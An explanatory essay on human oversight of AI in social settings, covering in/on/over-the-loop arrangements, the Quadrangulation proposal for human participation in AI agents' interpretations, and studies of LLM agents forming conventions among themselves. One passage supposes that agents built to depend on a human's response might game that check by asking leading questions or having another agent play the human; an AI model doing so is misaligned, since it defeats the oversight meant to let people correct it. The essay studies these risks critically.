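# Human-in-the-Loop Design for AI in Social Settings: Keeping People as Participants

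## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, correct or decide on an AI system's output before it takes effect. Engineers, companies and lawmakers mostly ask for one as a safeguard in case the software gets something wrong. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in their law-review article *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions.

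"Human in the loop" describes several different arrangements, and people who use the phrase may want quite different things from the human. Some theorists now argue that where AI systems work inside conversations, teams and institutions, people have to take an active part in the process itself, not only check its output from outside.

### In, on and over the loop

A woman loses her job and fills in an online form to claim unemployment benefit. Software compares the form with her employer's records and works out whether she qualifies. The agency can handle that result in three ways.

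With a human *in* the loop, the software drafts a decision on a claim, and no payment or refusal letter goes out until a caseworker opens the file and approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the software pays or refuses claims itself, while a caseworker monitors the decisions and can stop or reverse any that look odd. With a human *over* the loop, officials set the rules beforehand, but nobody reviews individual claims. Each month the officials check how many claims were refused, in which districts, and how many refusals were reversed on appeal.

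The three offices differ in what happens when every caseworker is off sick. In the first, claims pile up. In the second, decisions keep going out, but no one overturns the bad ones. In the third, nothing changes, because caseworkers there weren't looking at individual claims.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, turn this test into a definition. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They call the first a gate and the second a switch. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 shows why the distinction matters. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Although the levels are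 adjacent, if the human says nothing, the computer acts only at level 6.

By this definition, a compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if that person signs without thinking. Baum and Laux therefore reserve "human oversight" for someone who is prepared, and in a position, to watch the system and step in. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors review students' chats with an AI, uses the term the same way and does not count an approval step that people complete out of routine as oversight.

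The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use it for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance, the sense that fits the benefits office. Baum and Laux count setting rules in advance and periodic review as forms of being on the loop. According to *Singapore’s AI Governance Framework* (2019), a summary of that country's guidance, "over the loop" meant that humans could adjust the system's parameters and kept partial control. Readers of a policy that uses these terms should check what the person can actually do.

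Each arrangement has a drawback. Darapaneni and colleagues describe in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest, and liable to decay into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. A person on the loop has to stay vigilant, but vigilance fades over time. People over the loop can cover millions of cases but are late to see harm to any one claimant. Organisations can combine the three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sketches a combination for radiology in which a radiologist overrides a wrong reading, a safety officer reviews patterns across many cases, and a committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients.

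If the caseworker decides the claim herself and only consults the software, it seems odd to say that she is in the software's loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that many systems labelled "human in the loop" are really AI in the loop, because people remain the main decision-makers and the machine advises. The risk in these systems is that the person misreads the advice or relies on it too heavily. When the software makes most of the decisions, the risk is that it does the wrong thing before anyone stops it. Authority shifts towards the software with AI agents, which use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little direction between steps. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) call a human in the loop today's default, and many expect a move to people on the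 loop as confidence in the systems grows.

### Three lineages

The confusion is partly historical. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to three traditions, each with a different role for the person.

In aviation, the autopilot flies the plane, and the pilots prevent harm by staying ready to take over if the plane goes into a dive. (By Baum and Laux's definition, these pilots are "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", which shows how loosely people use the terms.) The pilots' presence changes nothing most of the time and is valuable only in rare emergencies.

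In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person's role is to authorise the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that deliver force only on a human command, those that select targets themselves while an operator can override them, and those that need no human input at all. The organisation was uneasy about the second category, and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The US directive on such weapons made the distinction harder to see because, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, it used "autonomous weapon system" for a class that included human-supervised weapons.

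In machine learning, the person in the loop can be a teacher. In active learning, for example, the system selects the training examples it is least certain about, and a human annotator labels them. The labels change how the model handles later cases, but the annotator does not authorise its decisions or step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these roles now all fall to the user of an AI agent. If an agent asks whether it may delete a folder, the user who clicks "allow" has to notice if the deletion would do damage, authorises it, and may also supply data for the next round of training. The click counts in all three ways even if the user is too tired to consider the request carefully.

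### Socially embedded AI

All three pictures centre on an action or a label, but much current AI produces text that people read, quote to each other and act on together.

An AI system is socially embedded when its outputs enter shared human practices and affect how people interpret things and coordinate. In *The Post-Turing Condition*, a short conceptual paper, Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens through human use. They say a language model's output has no meaning by itself and acquires social reality when people use it to make sense of things together. Philosophers disagree about whether the output has meaning by itself, but one can doubt that claim and still accept the second.

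A camera on a production line might photograph metal brackets and reject any that look cracked. A worker who doubts a rejection can check the bracket under a microscope. Whether the bracket is cracked does not depend on what the camera reported or on what the workers think of each other.

An assistant might read a team's messages and summarise a dispute over a late product launch. According to the summary, the team disagreed about how much testing was enough. One engineer would have said that the dispute was about who had the right to postpone the launch. The engineer may have a point even if every quotation in the summary is accurate, and no measurement will settle the question. Colleagues who missed the argument read the summary, and the manager plans the next meeting around testing. A week later the dispute really is about testing, because that is what everyone has been discussing.

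Because the difference depends on how people use a system, a system can move from one category to the other. If managers start citing the camera's rejection counts in arguments over which shift is careless, the camera has become socially embedded too. People can still check the brackets with the microscope, but they can't use it to decide what counts as careless.

### What the person is there for

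Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may fill. They stress that some of these roles are unrelated to accuracy, and that a regulator may accept worse performance for the sake of another value. For AI in social settings, most of the roles that matter serve one of three purposes: reducing errors, making someone accountable, or ensuring that a person really makes the decision. Jelinek and colleagues add a fourth, which is to give people a share in determining what things mean.

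A person in the loop may reduce errors by catching a plain mistake, correcting a bias, or noticing that a sound general rule does not fit the case. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, software estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one.

They also describe a real benefits case, in which Michigan's unemployment agency used a system named MIDAS to find fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, charged the recipients with fraud and, if they didn't reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were wrong, which is still a dreadful rate. The comparison is rough because the reviewed cases may have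 differed from the others, but it suggests that reviewers caught some of the errors. After a class-action lawsuit, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

A person in the loop may still miss the machine's errors. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a caseworker may confirm a fraud flag even though a payslip in the same file refutes it. Another reason is lack of practice, which Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described mainly for industrial process plants. The better the automation works, the less often the operator has to step in, and the operator's skill and feel for the state of the plant fade from disuse. Yet designers leave the operator to handle the abnormal situations they could not automate, which demand more skill than usual.

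When a decision goes wrong, people want to know who is accountable. Keeping a human in the loop can provide a named person, at least formally. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose AI agent proposes account freezes and other measures, and an employee who reviews about three hundred proposals a day. Over an eight-hour day without a break, that leaves about a minute and a half for each. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system's failure without the authority or information to prevent it. They think the lender remains responsible whatever the reviewer approved, but note that no court has yet divided responsibility between the two. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns lawmakers against making scapegoats.

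**A real human decision.** Some people hold that everyone has a claim to have a human make serious decisions about them, even if a machine would be just as accurate. One argument is that automated decisions violate people's dignity by reducing them to data profiles and giving them no chance to push back while it matters. Another is that a human can explain a refusal in terms that the refused person can weigh and contest. Critics find the dignity argument overblown, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues quote, called it "neo-Luddite". The second argument is weaker when officials don't understand the software's recommendation, because they can then only invent a justification afterwards.

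It is also hard to say when a decision is really the human's. Baum and Laux compare a judge who reads a risk score with a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display. In both cases, nothing happens until the human acts. But the judge could in principle reach the same judgement without the score, whereas the surgeon sees tissue boundaries that would be invisible without the display. Baum and Laux treat this dependence as a matter of degree, and years of working with a predictive tool can increase it without the person noticing. That may be harmless or even good in surgery, but it is more of a problem if the person's job was to provide an independent check.

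One purpose of keeping a human in the loop, illustrated by the team's dispute, is to give people a share in deciding what things mean. The engineer complains that the team's understanding of its own quarrel was settled without the engineer. Jelinek and colleagues want people to keep helping to form such interpretations and to be able to contest them. They call their design principle Quadrangulation and say explicitly that it is not an external human-in-the-loop mechanism.

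The word "constitutive" can mislead here because it has a different meaning in each pair of ideas. For Baum and Laux, a clerk who must click "approve" is constitutive because the process stops without the click. Jelinek and colleagues use the word for people without whom an interpretation is incomplete and cannot count as valid, and clicking "approve" does not make the clerk constitutive in that sense.

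A design can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. An attentive monitor on the loop may catch more wrong refusals than a bored caseworker who signs every one, but then most claimants never get a human decision. Caseworkers who hear each claimant out and sometimes overrule software that is more accurate than they are provide that decision, but they make more mistakes. Suppose the manager reads every summary of the team's disputes before it goes out, corrects the misquotations and signs it. There are then few errors, someone is accountable and a human has decided, but the engineer still had no say in defining what the argument was about.

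## How could people be part of an AI system's interpretations, and not only check them?

In *The Post-Turing Condition* (January 2026), Thorsten Jelinek, Patrick Glauner, Alvin Graylin and Yubao Qiu worry that AI systems will gradually take over interpretation, including establishing what people are talking about, and leave people with little part in it. This concerns them more than whether machines will become conscious. They propose Quadrangulation, a requirement that AI agents in social settings be unable to complete an interpretation without reference to a human who can contest it.

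In a hypothetical case, 400 residents of a neighbourhood write to their town council between March and July about teenagers who gather in a car park at night. The council, the police and the housing association each use an AI agent to handle such letters, and the agents exchange messages about how to classify them.

### From text to agents that settle things among themselves

Jelinek and colleagues' PRMO framework relates AI to four dimensions of human subjectivity: Perception, Representation, Meaning and the Real. A resident who lies awake listening to a motorbike is perceiving. Her email the next morning represents what she heard. Meaning develops when she and her neighbours discuss the noise and begin to see it as a policing problem, or as a result of a youth club closing. The Real is harder to define. In psychoanalysis it is whatever cannot be captured in words or images, while the philosopher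 Markus Gabriel, on whom Jelinek and colleagues draw, uses the term for the reality that people disagree about. On either reading, something about those nights goes beyond the emails and conversations, and may later upset a description that everyone thought was settled.

Jelinek and colleagues place language models at Representation only. A model learns from what people have written, so it has processed thousands of accounts of sleepless nights without experiencing one. Jelinek writes in a follow-up essay, *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, that a model carries traces of human emotion and conflict but does not suffer them as its own, and has no stake in how anyone regards it. This describes a language model running by itself. Many systems now also take in images and sound, use tools and keep records of what they did, and Jelinek and colleagues expect development in that direction to go through two steps.

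They call the first step Artificial Subjectivity. Jelinek's essay explains that it might come about when a model connected to perception, tools, memory and goals accumulates a history of its own and keeps encountering things that differ from what its training led it to predict. He calls the result an artificial subject "in the methodological sense", meaning that he treats the system as having a standpoint without claiming that it is conscious. If the council's agent had sorted letters for two years and its records showed that the housing office ignores anything labelled "other", it would sort letters differently from a new copy of the same model.

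Next is Synthetic Sociality, in which several such agents dealing with the same objects negotiate coherence and social order mainly among themselves. In the car park case, the three agents might settle on the label "antisocial behaviour" and keep using it, even though officials didn't choose it and residents wouldn't have either.

Jelinek has tried this on a small scale with three agents, built on the models GPT, Qwen and Gemma, that discuss topics from philosophy to the stock market in a shared channel on the chat service Discord. He reports that they challenge one another, adjust their positions and produce provisional syntheses, but says this is not yet Synthetic Sociality in the strong sense. The experiment provides little evidence even for the weak sense, because models that learned from human arguments will produce text that looks like an argument, and Jelinek doesn't measure whether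 the three agents settled on any lasting convention. Researchers have run much larger agent societies, which are a better guide.

In *Synthetic Sociality*, Dodik and Weigel (2026) use the name differently, for a social reality that technology companies partly fabricate as their products substitute for or mediate people's relationships. One person confiding in a chatbot could be an example. Jelinek and colleagues' meaning requires several agents, and the person may not be in the conversation at all.

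### Why a second subject?

The case for including people in the agents' interpretations rests on triangulation, an idea about how anyone can mean anything. The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced it in 1982, and Verheggen, in *Donald Davidson*, describes it as a creature interacting at once with another creature and with the world they share. Jelinek and colleagues cite Gabriel rather than Davidson, but Davidson's version is the one with the worked-out arguments.

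In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) asks what a child is responding to when she learns to say "table". Light travels from the table to her eyes, and her nerves carry signals inwards. The same light or the same signals would make her say the same word even if there were no table in the room. So why say that she is talking about the table, rather than the light or the signals?

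Davidson's answer requires a teacher as well as a child. The child finds tables similar to one another. The teacher does too, and also finds the child's utterances of "table" similar. If one line runs from the child towards the cause of her word, and another from the teacher towards the cause of the teacher's own reaction, the lines cross at the table. With the child alone, there is one line and no reason to stop at any particular point on it. Davidson insists that without a second creature, the question of where the cause lies has no answer, rather than one we can't discover.

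Crossing lines alone do not give the child the idea that she might be wrong. Davidson has a separate argument for how people get that idea. Someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised. To be surprised, he has to notice that his belief was false, so he must already have the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on his believing it. Davidson thinks people can only get this idea by communicating with others about a world they share. He compares it to measuring distance. A person bolted to the ground can tell in which direction a tree lies but not how far away it is, whereas someone free to move can work out the distance by taking the tree's direction from two places. In this comparison, the two speakers are like the two places, and language is the line between them. Davidson concedes that he doesn't know how to prove that people couldn't get the idea in some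 other way.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, argues that a person could get the idea of error without communicating with anyone. A walker sees a man on a hillside, comes closer, and two minutes later sees only a small withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so the walker can conclude that the earlier belief was false. The same person makes both observations, without talking to anyone. Ludwig also points out that having a concept is an ability, so even if the idea of error did require a language, it might not require any actual conversation. He thinks the crossing lines of triangulation do little to determine what thoughts are about.

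The walker is a good counterexample to the claim that all thought is social, but a weaker objection to Quadrangulation. One person can inspect a tree, but inspecting the car park can't settle whether the trouble there is "really" about policing, because the answer depends partly on how the neighbours see it. Defenders of Quadrangulation can therefore give up Davidson's general thesis, as long as they apply the principle only to questions whose answers depend partly on how the people involved see the situation.

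Davidson's triangle needs a second creature sufficiently like the first, but that creature need not be human. If software agents qualify, two of them and a pile of letters form a triangle, and the residents aren't needed. Davidson would have been reluctant to count them. He writes that an ignorant observer might explain a heat-seeking missile's behaviour by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, when the wants and beliefs belonged to the people who built it. But current agents can do a much wider range of things than a missile can, so the comparison does little to settle whether they qualify.

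Triangulation helps explain how agents could come to share meanings without people, but it can't by itself show that they shouldn't. It does give one practical reason to involve a resident, because the puzzle about the table also applies to the letters. The agents receive only text. They may be grouping the letters by what happened in the car park, or by wording, putting every letter that contains "gang" or "loitering" together and a letter about the broken street lamp elsewhere. Agents with similar training could agree perfectly and all be responding to the wording. The resident who was awake that night can also draw on their own experience of it.

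### Disagreement about the same thing

Gabriel, who teaches at the University of Bonn, holds that things exist only within domains, which he calls fields of sense. *Does the world even exist?* (Lüber, 2026) gives the example of a unicorn, which exists in the field of sense of literature and mythology but not in that of zoology. Gabriel holds that no field contains everything, and concludes that "the world", in the sense of all there is, does not exist. The idea of fields of sense is useful even without that conclusion. The same Friday night can appear as an offence in a police log and as a birthday in a teenager's diary, and it would be a mistake to ask which it is before asking in what setting.

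In *Fictions*, Gabriel also describes social life as a constant renegotiation of dissent between people with different points of view on one reality. When one person thinks something is true and another thinks it is false, reality enters as a third element, which he calls a "constitutive triangulation". Djordjevic (2025) quotes this passage in a review, *The Problem of Fiction*, and finds it so vague that it amounts to either no claim or a banal one.

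Gabriel's (2020) claim in *Symposium PERFORMING SOCIETY* can be read as saying only that people must be talking about the same thing to disagree, which is true and which Davidson also says. But the paper also states that the social exists only when several individuals disagree. This stronger claim looks false, because two friends carrying a sofa upstairs in complete harmony are doing something social. Gabriel could answer that they still see the sofa from different ends, but then "disagree" means little more than "have different positions".

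Jelinek and colleagues conclude from this that shared reference rests on structured disagreement, not consensus. Jelinek's essay in *Triple Illusion*, which appears to be earlier, gives the reasoning. People can be mistaken, and a shared object lets them correct one another. If everyone in the neighbourhood accepts "antisocial behaviour", nobody has a reason to go back to the letters or the car park until someone objects. For the disagreement to be structured, the parties must argue about the same nights and answer each other. Two residents are not disagreeing if one complains about the car park and the other about the bus timetable.

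This is persuasive if "not on consensus" isn't taken too far. Davidson thought an interpreter can only make sense of other people by finding them largely rational and mostly right about their surroundings, so disagreement stands out against a great deal of agreement. Jelinek's essay also presupposes what he calls "a basic human agreement", which includes mutual respect. The neighbours can disagree about what the trouble is, but they have to agree about where the car park is, what counts as midnight, and that the others deserve an answer.

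If Jelinek and colleagues are right, agreement on a classification among three AI agents working separately is no evidence that they have understood the residents' problem, although engineers would normally take it as a good sign. A design that rewards agents for converging may also remove the disagreements that would have led someone to check again.

Gabriel's philosophy is a doubtful foundation for this argument. Jelinek and colleagues say that triangulation establishes a field of sense, but in *Fields of Sense* Gabriel calls fields "generally unconstructed" and denies that they are perspectives or horizons. On his account, fields are already there and objects pass through them. If so, leaving people out of the triangle would cut them off from a field that exists anyway. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and a neighbourhood's understanding of its own troubles is plausibly one, since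 the neighbours partly make it by talking. But that argument is specific to social facts, and the general theory of fields adds little to it.

### What Quadrangulation requires

When two agents interpret an object together, the agents and the object form a triangle that includes no person. Jelinek and colleagues add a human subject as a fourth corner, so the structure becomes subject, agent, object, agent. They require the agents to treat that human as a constitutive reference within the shared context, meaning the common objects and understandings that everyone relies on. The agents' interpretation is incomplete without that reference.

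They describe the human's place as a "learned functional dependency". Training should make the agents depend on the human reference, not just instruct them to consult it. A translation program depends on a source text in roughly this way, because without the text it has nothing to translate.

They also say that a system fails if its agents reach a coherence of their own that prevents human revision. So agents may agree with each other, as long as people can still revise what the agents agreed on.

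Jelinek and colleagues deny that Quadrangulation is an external human-in-the-loop mechanism. With an external mechanism such as an approval step, the agents finish interpreting before the person sees the result. A marriage may need a registrar's signature to be valid, but it also needs two people who want to marry each other, and signing carefully doesn't make the registrar one of them. Similarly, improving the approval step doesn't make the approver a participant in the interpretation.

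### The car park, designed two ways

Suppose the three agents compare the 400 letters and put 310 of them under "antisocial behaviour". A council official opens twenty at random, sees that the label fits the wording of each, and signs off on the results. The police add patrols. Nobody in the building knows that many of the residents blame the closure of the youth club in May and had hoped the council would reopen it.

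We can apply the failure condition to this case. The agents reached their agreement without any resident. The official could have sent it back before signing, but the residents never had a chance to revise it. After the signature, revision becomes harder for everyone because the label goes into the patrol rota and the quarterly figures. The agents also match next month's letters against the category they already have, so they treat a letter that mentions the youth club as an antisocial-behaviour letter with an odd detail in it.

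This design clearly fails if someone whose situation the label describes must be able to revise it. If the requirement is only that some human can revise the label, the council can defend the design by saying that its official had the power to refuse.

In the other design, the council publishes the grouping as provisional, with the letters (names removed) under each label. Anyone in the neighbourhood can dispute a label or propose a different one. While a dispute is open, all three offices see the label marked as disputed, and the agents have to regroup the letters in response to the objection and show which ones moved. The police can still send a patrol on Friday, because nobody has to decide what the trouble is ultimately about before they do.

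A resident points out that 140 of the 310 letters mention the youth club or say that the teenagers have nowhere to go. Another replies that the letters started in March, two months before the club closed. An official checks the dates and confirms this. The agents split the category in two, and the neighbours keep arguing about how much the closure made things worse. Triangulation is supposed to let residents correct the agents and be corrected themselves when the record shows they are wrong, as happens here.

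This design passes because the agents' initial agreement didn't prevent revision, but only as long as objections can actually change the result. A council that logged each objection, reran the agents and returned the same labels would prevent revision while appearing to invite it.

Even the honest version may satisfy the failure condition without satisfying the principle, because the agents produced a finished classification and the residents contested it afterwards. If the council treats thirty days of silence as acceptance, the label could become final while a neighbourhood is away on holiday in August. In Baum and Laux's terms, the residents would then be on the loop, with only the option to intervene. To make them constitutive, the agents would have to treat the residents' account of what the letters are about as a missing input. The agents could count letters by street and date and quote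 recurring phrases, but they would leave the description of the trouble blank until residents had helped to write it.

The failure condition is a weaker test than the principle requires, because a good appeals procedure could pass it. The principle requires something that most appeals procedures aren't designed to provide, and engineers would need a way to build it. Several existing techniques might work, but Jelinek and colleagues don't choose among them.

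### What the proposal leaves open

Jelinek and colleagues say they propose no specific technical implementation. They also offer no metric and report no experiment, so a reader who accepts every step of their argument still wouldn't know how to tell whether a given product complies.

The most important omission is that Jelinek and colleagues write of "the human subject" without saying which human. The car park case involves the official, the residents who wrote, the residents who didn't, the teenagers, and the firm that built the agents. The label describes the teenagers, but they sent no letters. A design that made the agents dependent on the 400 complainants could satisfy the principle as stated and still leave out the people with the most to lose from the result. The principle also includes no rule for when people contest each other's readings, which is the normal case if social life consists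 of disagreement.

It is also unclear how anyone would verify a learned dependency. An engineer could withhold the residents' replies and see whether the agents finalise a label anyway, then enter one well-founded objection and one baseless one and see whether the agents treat them differently. The second test is needed because agents that gave way to every objection would look perfectly dependent but be useless. Passing both tests still wouldn't show what the agents will do a year later, after more training. Agents that need a resident's reaction might also learn shortcuts to get one, such as asking leading questions or having another agent play the resident.

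A system can also have dependency without contestability, or the reverse. A machine-learning system may depend on its annotators, who usually have no way to dispute what it does with their labels. A benefits claimant with a right of appeal can contest a decision even though the software needed nothing from the claimant beyond a form. Jelinek and colleagues want both properties at once. A "functional dependency" alone doesn't give people a way to contest decisions, which matters more to them than whether the system depends on them.

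Published discussion of Quadrangulation by people other than Jelinek is hard to find, and his own follow-up essay develops the idea most clearly. The essay responds to a change of mind by Gabriel, who used to say that a model of thinking doesn't think, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. According to Jelinek, Gabriel now holds that language models may think without being conscious. In *We Do Not Know*, Das Goetheanum's report of a panel discussion, Gabriel leans the same way, asking whether processing thoughts is not itself thinking.

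If Gabriel is right, the claim that machines can't really interpret becomes a weaker argument for requiring people to take part. Jelinek offers a different argument. He writes that machines may think and create, but that a system's capacity to judge gives it no right to determine what ought to be done, and that people and institutions remain answerable for what they delegate. One of his working axioms is that Synthetic Sociality "must remain contestable", with its premises, decisions and consequences open to challenge.

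This is a better foundation than triangulation because it doesn't depend on whether Davidson was right about the child and the table, or on any prediction about what machines will never do. The axiom is also more modest than Quadrangulation. A council could comply by publishing its labels and hearing objections, as in the provisional design, even if its agents could still finish alone. Jelinek still writes that humans must remain "constitutively involved" in negotiating meaning, so he hasn't dropped the stronger demand, but the axiom is the part an auditor could begin to check.

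Defenders of the original paper can fairly reply that its critics are asking for a specification, while Jelinek and colleagues are raising an earlier question. Someone has to decide whether to let three agents agree on an interpretation before anyone measures how well residents can contest it. The council could decline to connect the agents. It could also buy a program that sorts letters by street and date, and let a public meeting decide what the trouble is. Measuring oversight would not lead the council to that option, because oversight metrics take the system as given.

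The reply addresses the complaint that there is no implementation, since an argument for not building something doesn't need one. It is much weaker on the question of which human should be involved. A council deciding whether to connect the agents has to know whose part in the interpretation the agents would take over, and whom to invite to the meeting if it doesn't connect them.

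## Can AI agents settle shared meanings without people?

AI agents can settle on shared labels without people, at least in games designed by researchers. Philosophers disagree about whether a label that only machines have agreed on means anything. The answer affects what the council in the car park case would give up by connecting its three agents. If the agents only match each other's outputs, their coordination resembles meaning, but the label gains meaning when officials and residents read it. If the exchange itself creates meaning, the agents may have decided what the trouble is before anyone reads the label.

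### Can an exchange create meaning?

Two people meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but they both step to the same side, and then they do it again. Neither wants this, yet the interaction keeps itself going for a few seconds and both have to deal with it.

In 2007 Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo published a theory of social understanding, called participatory sense-making, that addresses such dynamics. It holds that people make sense of a situation through interacting, rather than by working it out privately and then sharing their conclusions. The interaction develops a pattern of its own, which changes how each person makes sense of things and can generate meaning that none of them had alone. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) gives the example of a classroom discussion that produces an insight belonging to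 the group more than to any one speaker. The neighbours' idea that the teenagers "have nowhere to go" could easily have started this way.

The theory only applies if the participants are autonomous and remain so during the interaction. Cuffari and colleagues rely on an earlier assessment of language models against three conditions for autonomy. A system has to maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, have its own norms, by which things can go well or badly for it, and actively regulate its dealings with its environment. A bacterium arguably meets all three conditions, but a language model doesn't, even when it works unsupervised. People have to build it and keep it running, and its training objective came from outside. Cuffari and colleagues conclude that a model can't be a participant in the strict sense.

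Cuffari and colleagues also reject the idea that a chatbot is just another tool. People bring the habits of conversation to it and adjust to what it produces, as they would with a person. They call this "susceptive sense-making", from a Latin verb for taking something up from below. The person has to sustain all of the meaning, because nobody else in the exchange has a stake in it.

They cite the extra work that falls on users as a sign of this. In one set of early ChatGPT logs, users opened with remarks such as "this is not a task" to signal that more was coming, but the model gave a long answer without waiting. Newer models may be better at waiting. But how well a model takes turns doesn't establish whether it is autonomous, so the logs support the claim about extra work more than the claim about autonomy.

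Cuffari and colleagues mostly discuss one person talking to one model. If we extend their account to the council's agents, the agents' exchange has the form of a conversation, but none of them makes sense of what is said. The first official to read the label would have to supply all of its meaning.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the definition of autonomy. Under that definition, the agents would not count as participants, however well they coordinated, unless they also became self-maintaining in the required sense. Someone who thinks a word gets its meaning from how a community uses it, whether or not the users keep themselves alive, could accept every fact in the paper and still hold that the agents mean something by "antisocial behaviour".

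### A reading that nobody has accepted

Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, starts from hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. Razeghi describes a "two-agent interpretive loop", in which one agent is a person and the other is a language model. If a council official used a model to read the residents' letters, the loop would go roughly like this:

1. The official starts with a horizon, meaning everything she already knows and assumes about the neighbourhood.
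2. She forms a question, such as what the letters are about, and sends it to the model along with the letters.
3. The model processes the question, the letters and any documents it retrieves, and generates a continuation. Its training and the system's rules limit what it can produce. It may also return a clarifying question.
4. The official reads the output, compares it with the letters and with what she knows, and accepts, changes or rejects it.
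5. Her view of the neighbourhood has now shifted a little, so she asks a different question next time.

Razeghi calls the model's output a "candidate reading". It becomes someone's interpretation only when a person adopts it and can answer for it. The main danger is what Razeghi calls interpretive misplacement, where people treat fluent output as the settled meaning even though nobody has stated its assumptions, kept the alternatives or identified the supporting passages.

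The council's arrangement makes this mistake easy to make. The housing association's agent produces a candidate reading, the police's agent takes it as input, and the council's agent receives a version that two other systems already use. The reading looks established even though no person has accepted it.

Razeghi agrees that machines only do something resembling interpretation, and reserves understanding for people with a history and a tradition. This is partly a choice of words, made for safety, and the practical advice doesn't depend on it. Someone who believes that models understand could still insist that a named official be accountable for the council's reading of the letters.

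### Do people and models make meaning together?

In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that models, people and institutions construct meanings and values together in repeating loops. Like Cuffari and colleagues, Johnson works in the enactive tradition, which explains thinking through a creature's active engagement with its surroundings, but Johnson applies participatory sense-making to AI design more freely than they do. For Johnson, how a companion chatbot such as Replika adapts to a user over time matters, as does its fluency.

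Johnson also thinks that a prompt helps to produce an answer rather than retrieving one the model already had. In tests in 2022, Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers to nearly equivalent questions about family, depending on whether the wording was "important", "not important" or "unimportant". These results fit Johnson's view, but they could also mean that an early model was bad at handling negation.

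Johnson agrees that there is no finished meaning inside the machine, but would object to calling the machine's part a mere imitation, since on this view nobody's part is complete by itself. However, contributions to a shared result can differ in kind. A river and the farmers beside it shape a valley together, but only the farmers can be mistaken about the valley. Johnson recognises a distinction of this kind, and cites a proposal that a system genuinely participates in meaning-making only if it maintains itself, adapts through its own history and acts autonomously. Cuffari and colleagues say language models fail similar conditions.

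None of these accounts describes machines creating a meaning entirely by themselves. They differ more on what happens when people get involved late. For Cuffari and colleagues, only the people who read the label make sense of it, however late they read it. For Razeghi, somebody should have examined the candidate reading before the offices relied on it. In Johnson's loops, the situation may also have changed by the time people get involved. Once the police have sent patrols because of the label, residents will write letters about the patrols.

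This last point only requires the agents to settle on a label and keep using it, which researchers can test. The agents don't have to mean anything by the label.

### A game of matching names

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language models could form a convention with nobody in charge. The test was a naming game, which researchers had already used to study conventions among people.

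In each round, a program pairs two agents at random and shows both the same list of possible names, such as letters of the alphabet. Each agent picks one without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent then sees what its partner chose. The agents remember only their own last few rounds and aren't told that they belong to a larger group.

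The populations ranged from 24 to 200 agents. At first the agents chose different names, but before long nearly all the agents in a population used the same one. No agent could see the whole population or was assigned to coordinate it.

Ashery and colleagues also found a collective bias. Agents with no history showed no preference between certain names when tested individually, yet populations settled on some of these names much more often than others. This can happen if, after a few rounds, an agent is slightly more likely to keep one name than another following a mismatch. The difference doesn't appear in an agent's first choice, but it grows as the agents keep interacting.

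Another experiment included agents that always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did. Once this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the population switched to its name. The required size depended on the model.

These are conventions, like driving on the left, but they are not yet interpretations, because the agents scored points only for matching and the letters didn't refer to anything. When Davidson's child and teacher both respond to a table, one of them can be wrong about whether a table is there, whereas an agent in the naming game can be wrong only about which letter its partner will pick.

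The game does resemble one part of the council's problem. If the three offices reward their agents for labelling letters consistently, the reward favours agreement whether or not the label fits. An agent whose supplier has fixed its categories would act like a committed minority, and the other two might adapt to it. An auditor who tested each agent separately for bias could find nothing wrong and miss the label they would settle on together.

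### Do agents on Moltbook influence each other?

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is larger and messier than the naming game. It is a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote in thousands of communities called submolts. People can read the site but are not supposed to post. More than two million agents had registered by February, though far fewer ever wrote anything.

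Three studies of its early weeks reach conclusions that seem to conflict. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents converge on community norms and enforce them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) finds that agents hardly affect one another. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the site has the features of a social network but mostly lacks the social behaviour.

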